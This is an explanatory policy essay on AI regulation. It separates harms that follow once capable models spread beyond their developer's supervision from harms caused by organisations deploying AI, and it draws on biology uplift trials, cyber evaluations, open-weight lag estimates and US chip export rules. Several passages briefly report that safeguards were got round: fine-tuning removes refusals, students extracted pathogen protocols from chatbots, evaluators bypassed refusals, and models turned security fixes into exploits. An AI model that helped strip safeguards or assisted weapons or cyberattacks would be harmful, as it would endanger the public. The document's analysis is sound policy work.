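# Proliferation Harms and Commercial Harms as Separate Targets of AI Regulation

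## Where the two kinds of harm arise, and how to tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws and official rules on how organisations build, share and use AI systems. Much of it responds to one of two worries. The first is that capable AI models may spread to people nobody supervises, some of whom may use them for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. The second is that companies and public bodies may sell or rely on AI in areas where mistakes can harm people, such as hiring, lending and medicine.

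A *proliferation harm* is one that becomes possible because a capable model has passed, by release, sale, theft or copying, to people its developer cannot supervise. A *commercial harm* is one that an AI product or service causes when an identifiable organisation sells or uses it in the ordinary way. "Commercial" is slightly loose, since the term also covers harm caused by a scoring tool that a court or county welfare office relies on. Neither label is a legal term. Several writers on AI policy draw a similar distinction, but the field has no settled names for it.

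The distinction is easy to lose in politics. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. News coverage described both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI laws, though they have little in common. The Colorado act covers bias in automated decisions about individuals, while SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

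### From training to a finished product

An AI model begins as a list of random numbers. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024), an AI researcher who helped develop the staged training behind today's language models, explains how training changes those numbers. The developer feeds in text that has been converted to numbers. The computer combines these with the model's own numbers through multiplication and addition, compares the result with a target (usually the next word of the text), and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the target. After many repetitions, the model's numbers, called its *weights*, hold whatever it has learned. Anyone who has the weights and a short program to run them has the model. For Meta's Llama 3, that program is fewer than 300 lines long.

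Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, which a regulator can measure before anyone uses the model. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a legislative hearing, gives the main examples. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set it ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

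Such a threshold is only a proxy for danger. In 2022, as the same paper recounts, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The system was narrow and specialised, and fell far below any threshold of this size.

While a model is in training, a regulator has only a few large organisations to deal with. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the path from chip design to injury into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, platforms such as online marketplaces and social networks, and end users. The early stages are highly concentrated. By their figures, NVIDIA has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, and a single company, ASML, supplies all the lithography machines that leading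 factories use for advanced chips. This concentration makes enforcement practical but also indiscriminate, because a limit on chips holds back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work.

When training ends, the developer decides who gets the weights. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can refuse a request, keep logs, suspend an account or quickly replace the model with a corrected version, and a regulator with the right powers can order it to do any of these. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) uses it to illustrate a dispute that Stout thinks is less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute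 it.

Once the weights are public, the provider loses most of its controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, describes the release of a potentially dangerous open-weight model as generally irreversible, even if someone discovers the danger later. The developer can publish a repaired version, but people who built on the old one may not adopt it.

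They can also change it by *fine-tuning*, which is further training that adapts a finished model and costs very little compared with the original training. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2 72b, a Chinese model whose answers repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie. Outside developers retrained it in about 0.03 per cent of the time the original training took. The new version's answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state of disputed status and gave an account of the mass detention of Uyghurs. Many readers will regard that as an improvement, but the same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with a scam or a weapon.

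Researchers are working on weights that resist such tampering, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), no method yet gives reliable assurance for a model that anyone can alter and pass on. Interviews in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggest that predicting a released model's later uses is about as hard as controlling them, because the model can serve purposes its developer never thought of.

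At the end of the path, a *deployer* builds the model into a product or a decision, such as a loan screen, a hospital alert or a companion chatbot. A regulator knows most about what is at stake at this stage. Curl and Rozenshtein note that an agency can set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool, or a limit on bias for a hiring tool, and check compliance against real data. Even when the deployer is hiding, sellers and platforms can sometimes block the final step, because a person who wants to make a pathogen must still buy materials and an influence campaign needs somewhere to publish.

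### Release and deployment

Howard wrote his essay about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on large models that used the words "release" and "deploy" without defining them. He defines *release* as making a model's weights and code available to others, free or for money, and *deployment* as creating and running a system that uses them, whether inside the developer's company or for the public. ChatGPT, for instance, is a deployed application, separate from the model inside it. Soon after publication, Howard added a note saying that committee staff in California had told him the bill's definition of AI was always meant for systems, and that its application to models was a drafting error.

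He recommends regulating deployment and leaving release alone. He argues that weights on a disk do nothing, and that harm can occur only when someone connects a model to inputs and lets its outputs affect the world. A deployed system can have human oversight, monitoring and an appeals process, and the law already forbids theft, illegal racial profiling and much else that people might do with one. He also argues that if anyone can cheaply retrain a model after release, no developer can show beforehand that it is safe. Requiring developers to do so would amount to a ban on open release above the threshold, even if the rule's drafters did not intend one. His earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), argued for regulating applications because such rules address real harms and make those most responsible directly liable.

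The practical argument is strong, and anyone who favours safety tests before release has to answer it. The argument about inert numbers establishes less than Howard needs, because it identifies only the step at which harm happens, and a regulator also has to know when someone can still prevent it. Howard writes that there is no technical way to confine released weights to a chosen group, and that another developer can always strip the safeguards from open software, so the law can only define what is legal. That is usually enough to deter a bank or a hospital, which has a licence and assets to lose, but it may do little to deter an extortionist in another country. His recommendation therefore suits commercial harms much better than proliferation harms, and one can accept the distinction without accepting the recommendation.

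A year earlier, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had separated two problems along similar lines in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The "deployment safety problem" is the difficulty of preventing a deployed model from causing harm. The "proliferation problem" is that models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. Both concern severe threats to public safety, so the deployment safety problem is narrower than commercial harm and doesn't include, for example, a biased hiring tool. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for the most advanced models to complement, not replace, urgent action on the risks of existing AI systems.

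### Five points of comparison

| | Proliferation harm | Commercial harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | A user outside the developer's supervision: a criminal, a hostile state, a careless amateur | The company or public body that sells or uses the product |
| Can anyone find that person? | Often not, or only in another jurisdiction | Usually |
| Can anyone undo the act? | Nobody can recall the copies | The organisation can withdraw the product and reverse many decisions, though some injuries are permanent |
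| Observed or forecast? | Deepfakes and voice-cloning scams observed; engineered pandemics forecast | Observed, in many documented cases |
| Which authority acts? | Before the spread, trade, security and AI regulators; afterwards, mainly the police | Regulators for each sector, consumer and civil-rights agencies, civil courts |

Writers who use the word "proliferation" tend to have the worst cases in mind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that capabilities could reach foreign adversaries, or "rogue or incautious actors" who might cause artificial pandemics or major cyberattacks. Open release is only one way for capabilities to spread. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) adds small models, hidden models, augmented models and decentralised processes, and argues that these are less visible to regulators and harder to control than the large, centralised training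 on which existing rules depend.

The two kinds of harm differ most in how easily the person responsible can be found. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that oversight of open models depends heavily on the openness of their users, and that malicious users will not be open. An employer or a lender is easier to find, but that does not settle who should pay. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a system that produces plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it. Lawyers would like to place liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, but reasonable people disagree about who that is in this case.

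Whether harm can be undone affects when a rule should apply. Prevention is more valuable where harm is permanent, but it requires a forecast, so a preventive rule may be too broad. A rule that applies after the event can draw on experience, but the burden falls first on the victims, who must sue. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that many of them cannot afford a lawyer or have lost too little individually to justify a case. Commercial harms can also be permanent, as when a patient dies after a missed diagnosis. It would therefore be a mistake to reserve prevention for proliferation harms and lawsuits for commercial ones.

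The authorities differ too. In the United States, the agencies that already deal with AI products include the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for hiring, the Department of Housing and Urban Development for housing and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for credit. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, use this division of authority as an argument against a single new AI agency, which would have to absorb these powers or coordinate with all the agencies that hold them. None of these four agencies has obvious authority over model weights on an anonymous person's computer.

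### Hard cases

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a hosted model, and a criminal group uses them to attack a power company. This is a proliferation harm rather than a commercial one, because the developer never sold or offered the weights. The developer is still easy to find, and a regulator could have required it to guard the weights better. A law that covered only deployment would not allow that requirement, because weights in storage are not a running system.

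A harm counts as a proliferation harm only if the spread of the model made it possible. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model, runs it on its own computers, and the model misreads a scan. The harm is commercial, because the hospital is an identifiable organisation using AI in its ordinary work. If a hosted model of the same quality would have misread the scan too, the harm is only commercial, even though the developer cannot supervise the hospital. If the developer had already corrected the fault and the hospital was still running the old copy, the harm is also a proliferation harm, because a provider that hosted the model could have replaced it for every customer at once.

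When a fraudster pays for a hosted service and uses it to write convincing letters to pensioners, the harm is neither a proliferation harm nor a commercial harm. The provider still holds the model's weights and can close the account, and the fraud is not an ordinary use of the service by an identifiable organisation. Fraud law applies, as it would if the letters were handwritten. One could argue that the harm is commercial because the provider sold a defective product with weak safeguards, but that requires the provider to be at fault, and a dishonest customer is not enough. If the provider closes the account, the fraudster may switch to a downloaded model, and any harm from further fraud would then be a proliferation harm.

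A company that sells an app for making sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) involves both kinds of harm. It takes an open-weight model, removes any safeguards, and sells the result. Access to the weights makes the alteration possible, and the app's ordinary use causes the injury. Curl and Rozenshtein note that nearly all US states prohibit deepfake intimate images made without consent, and that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them when notified. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models should be liable for foreseeable harms, modeled on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software supplied in the course of business as a product subject to no-fault liability. Under such rules, a court could close the company, but it could not retrieve the altered model if the company had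 already shared it.

### A similar line in California

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee organised its May 2025 hearing around two technologies. *Automated decision systems* are relatively simple tools that predict something about a person and turn the prediction into a score, classification or recommendation. *Frontier models* are the most advanced general-purpose models. The paper described the risks of automated decision systems as "concrete, common" and those of frontier models as, for now, "speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic or even existential.

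Its evidence on automated decisions is a list of cases. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring tool in 2015 because it had learned from ten years of mostly male applications and was excluding women. A 2019 study found that a tool hospitals used to find high-risk patients gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients' care. A 2021 study found that a tool installed in hundreds of US hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. Journalists and researchers could document these failures because they could examine the organisations and the people affected.

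The paper's evidence on frontier models was mostly demonstrations and warnings. In a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), students took an hour to get past chatbots' safeguards and obtain the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with protocols for making them, though nobody made one. The committee borrowed the term "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report* to describe the choice between regulating early, with rules that may prove unnecessary, and waiting until the damage may already be done. It judged the danger remote in the spring of 2025, when the models were much weaker than they are now. Even then, the paper classed deepfakes among frontier risks and counted them as a harm that had already occurred.

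The legislature's proposals followed the same division. AB 1018, then under consideration, would give people the right to know when an automated system was involved in a serious decision about them, to opt out, to correct their data and to appeal. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess them for "critical harm" such as mass casualties.

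The committee, however, distinguishes between technologies, while the distinction between proliferation and commercial harm concerns how injury comes about. The two distinctions often coincide, but a frontier model sold as a therapist does commercial harm if it gives a user dangerous advice, and the drug-design system of 2022 was a narrow tool that posed a proliferation risk because of who might get hold of it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports caution about sorting by technology. It finds that systems that generate text or images differ enough from predictive ones in their training, outputs and supply chains to undermine the assumptions behind existing rules. It still advises legislators to target uses and their effects, and to use technical proxies sparingly.

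### Two ways a rule can fail

A rule may target the wrong thing, or it may achieve its aim but damage another aim. Guha and colleagues call the first failure *regulatory mismatch* and the second *value conflict*.

Their main example of mismatch is a restriction on large language models meant to prevent biological attacks. An attacker could instead use a smaller model, a proprietary model, or a library. When they wrote, it was unclear how much a released model adds to what an attacker could already do (its *marginal risk*), and they found pointers on Wikipedia much like those in the MIT exercise. Controls on laboratories or on suppliers of raw materials might do more to prevent attacks.

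Mismatch also occurs in rules on commercial use. US employment guidance treats it as a sign of discrimination if an employer selects a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the majority's rate. If half of the male applicants are selected, for example, at least 40 per cent of the women should be. Guha and colleagues describe how companies turn this guideline into a target for their software and meet it by discarding data that correlate with sex or race. If the discarded data were also the best predictor of job performance, the tool becomes less accurate and arguably no fairer.

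In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. This is a fair criticism of a law on catastrophic harm, since it means the bill's coverage might not match the risk. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. That would be a serious defect in a law on hiring or hospitals, but it matters much less in a bill about mass casualties, because a model can be dangerous in the wrong hands without any such use.

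Conflicts between values are harder to fix, since better drafting may only make them more visible. To find out whether a system is biased, an agency needs to know the race or sex of the people the system affects, but privacy law requires the agency to collect as little personal data as it can. According to Guha and colleagues, when a presidential order required US federal agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 reported data problems that hindered them.

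Rules on proliferation and rules on commercial use can conflict in the same way. Limiting open release may keep a model from criminals, but also from outside researchers who would have checked it for bias. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the reverse case, in which a government encourages open-weight models to keep a few companies from gaining too much power, which makes it harder to restrain malicious users or enforce any rule against them.

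## How much the spread of capable models adds to harm

People who treat the spread of models as a danger in its own right usually rely on a short argument:

1. Some AI models can give a person substantial help in causing grave harm.
2. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them.
3. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
4. Releasing such a model therefore adds a risk that later rules cannot reach.

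Few people dispute that developers cannot recall model weights once they are public. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) are broadly sympathetic to open release, and some of them worked at organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, still lists the developer's inability to withdraw access among five properties that distinguish open models.

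Safeguards on open-weight models are not very durable, since fine-tuning can remove them and the developer no longer controls who uses the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. One of them occasionally refused, and the evaluators easily got past the refusals. Users also find ways around the safeguards on hosted models, but the provider can respond once it notices.

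The conclusion is slightly too strong, because later rules can still reach a cloud company that runs the model for customers, a website that offers altered versions, and the person who commits the crime, though not a copy on a private computer. The argument also has a gap, since a release adds little risk if the same person could get equal help from a search engine or a hosted chatbot. Evidence is needed to establish how much help models give and how much of it is new, and the answers differ between sexual imagery, biology and hacking.

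### The argument in 2023

When Anderljung and colleagues described the "proliferation problem", they did not think any available model was yet dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. They noted that training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, while running a finished one was vastly cheaper, so many more people could misuse such a model than build one. Those people might gain access because the developer released the model, a competitor built an equally good one, or someone stole the original, possibly before the developer had offered it to anyone.

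Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how long AI capabilities took to spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month, researchers at Stanford University used outputs from an OpenAI model to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. An open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein structure prediction system, took about two years. They did not claim that these cases were typical, and noted that some were benign. The examples are good evidence that capabilities spread, but weak evidence that the spread injures people. The example closest to harm is a batch of fake social media accounts with computer-generated faces.

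Anderljung and colleagues recommended holding back potentially dangerous models until developers could deploy them safely. They compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company responsible has had time to fix it. The comparison holds only if someone uses the delay to fix the problem. They also pointed out that a developer may not learn how important it was to contain a model until after the model is out.

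### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk, or what a release adds to what people could already do, in six steps they adapted from computer security. One of their cases is the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
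2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram, which used older techniques, had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish what defences exist. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation, Stop NCII, coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users could adapt these models to depict a particular person, and people with no technical skill could then use the adapted version. Developers of hosted image generators can enforce restrictions that users of open models easily avoid. Several incidents had already caused clear harm.
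5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Many of the models ran on a phone or a laptop, so it was no longer feasible to keep them out of circulation. It was still feasible to act against specially adapted models and against the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if developers made all future models safe, people would go on misusing the old ones, and some would share the results on anonymous or encrypted platforms.

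Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here and that good defences were hard to find. They also worried that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse might overwhelm the police. Laws already ban distributing such images, so much of the added risk comes from their volume.

Abuse imagery is therefore the clearest case of a proliferation harm that has already happened. Restricting the next release would do little to reduce it, because the models already in circulation are good enough to produce it. Because a release cannot be undone, there is reason to be cautious before a capability gets out and to concentrate afterwards on sellers of the tools and the platforms that carry the images.

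Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not make the studies wrong. Researchers disagreed about open models partly because they made different assumptions and answered different parts of the question.

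How much harm a model adds depends on what it is compared with. A model that writes attack software may add little to what a hosted model can do, but a lot to what a criminal can do unmonitored. Comparing a new model with open models that are already available can also mislead. If each release is only slightly better than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the total becomes large over ten releases. Measuring from a fixed starting date would avoid this. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against the benefits of openness and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

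### Biology

Much of the fear about biological weapons concerns people with no training. The research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI can make up for a lack of training, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

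The AI group had access to the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. In that respect, the participants were more like people using an open-weight model without safeguards than like ordinary customers.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. About 69 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.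 Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The headline result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the process into separate tasks. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now well out of date.

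AI looks much more helpful when the work stays on a computer. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

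One explanation for the gap between the computer and the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. If that is the main obstacle, better models will not remove it quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this explanation by re-examining participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials but only 12 had completed the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main problem. The re-examination found that only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked, and that bad advice from the models was often the reason others had not.

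On the new count, up to 41 per cent of those who could have succeeded did so, instead of 21 per cent. The higher figure may exaggerate how well the others would have done with good advice, since people who got the first part right may also have been better at the second. But the reanalysis shows that the models caused some of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that new trials could find a larger benefit. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent them.

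The risk of an outbreak would rise by less than novices' success in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold increase in novices' success with AI, if found in a repeat of the wet-lab trial, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement, but even a doubling would matter a great deal when the possible harm is a pandemic.

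Trained scientists may be a greater concern than novices, and a trial of undergraduates is weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for research that raised concerns about biological weapons. Anthropic found the conversations and blocked them voluntarily. The developer of an open-weight model would not ordinarily see such conversations.

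### Cyberattacks

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, the researchers knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same technology to repair their systems. The researchers based their judgement on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Tests from 2026 give reason to re-examine that assumption.

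AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 hacking tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also ran both models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a hosted model released almost seven months before it, then stalled.

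Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 went further. TechInformed reports that it completed the same exercise in one of ten attempts, after evaluators from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had given it initial access to the network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed the model significantly below the most recent frontier models. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-defended real one, because nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them.

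The cost of an attack also matters, because an attacker can make more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave a more practical demonstration. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The work was done for research, and Firefox's developers had already found the flaws. Even so, it means that the time between publishing a fix and installing it has become more dangerous, and no provider can cut off an attacker who runs the model privately.

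Capability tests do not show which tools criminals use. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses records that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' computers. The attackers had been using hosted tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. If monitored services already help criminals this much, an open model of similar ability adds less harm than the argument from irreversibility suggests. However, records from hosted tools cannot show how many other attackers run open models.

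Opinion among supporters of open models has become less settled. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, asked whether he had underestimated the danger. He was writing after "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, which he saw as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working. The disclosures are evidence that AI has changed the search for flaws, but they do not show how much of the change is due to open models.

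### How long withholding a model delays its spread

Even if a company keeps a powerful model on its own computers, people will eventually be able to download one that is just as good. The usual way to estimate the delay is to take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find when a hosted model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far open-weight models lagged on 3 December 2026. The best one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability.

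| Source and date | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days, or about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

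Open models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability, which is mildly reassuring. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its latest figure open models have narrowed the gap. But Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The lag measured on any single day also depends on release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag had since grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

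These figures leave out some of the delay. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Many people also lack computers that can run the largest open-weight models, although they can rent such computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year. An attacker who can afford to rent computers may therefore have to wait three to seven months for a capability, and one with only a home computer perhaps a year.

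Withholding a model therefore delays the spread of its capabilities only for a limited time, and the value of the delay depends on how people use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. A few months can be useful for this if users install the fixes, but that is a short time for anything that requires new laboratories, factories or laws.

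It is also a short time for gathering evidence. Hong and colleagues finished their biology trial on 22 August 2025 and dated their paper 18 February 2026, almost six months later. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such trials can take months to plan and run before the analysis begins. If a government waits for a trial of the latest hosted model before deciding whether such a model is safe to release, an equally capable one will probably already be public. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight models are now far ahead of the models the novices used in 2025.

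The lag also depends on who withholds weights. If every American developer had stopped releasing weights before December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available, and the lag on Raschka's measure would still have been 93 days. If the Chinese developers had stopped instead, the lag would have been at most 177 days, because Amazon Ergo was public. When one company, or even one country, withholds its weights, it delays wide access only until the next capable developer publishes.

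## How governments have tried to limit the spread

Governments can try to slow the spread of capable AI by restricting the chips used for training, the export of model weights, the copying of hosted models through their answers, or the publication of weights. The United States has tried or considered all four, and California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, with their government's encouragement.

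### Chips

The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. The department's export licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the aim was to keep the chips from China's military and intelligence services, which might use them for weapons design, planning and mass surveillance. In October 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement for certain chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate.

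The bureau had a rival state in mind for its chip controls, not criminals. An extortionist who downloads a finished model needs few chips, so the controls affect proliferation harm indirectly. Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models, and anything that slows their training also slows the supply of such models to everyone else.

US policy has been uneven. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, allowing case-by-case review of exports to China. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence, through a gap in export controls. Quartz (2026) reports that the gap appeared after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era chip rule. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued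 guidance explaining that such sales had needed a licence all along.

Companies could also get around the controls by training models on rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

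The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies in those countries can buy chips without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. Chinese retailers and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

The threshold for "significant" is fairly low. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. This is less than 0.3 per cent of the 4.27 billion units that the bureau's 2025 framework would have let an approved company install in one country by the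 end of 2026. The bureau considered a cluster of that larger size about a year behind what the most advanced models would need. A cluster just below the new threshold, running continuously at 40 per cent of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The rule is likely to make it hard to train a flagship model in any one overseas data centre. Centres networked to work as one count as a single centre. A developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected centres, but these would be more useful for fine-tuning or serving customers than for training a flagship model. The rule cannot affect model weights that are already public.

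*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports the first signs of the rule's effect, citing unnamed people familiar with two Chinese companies. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

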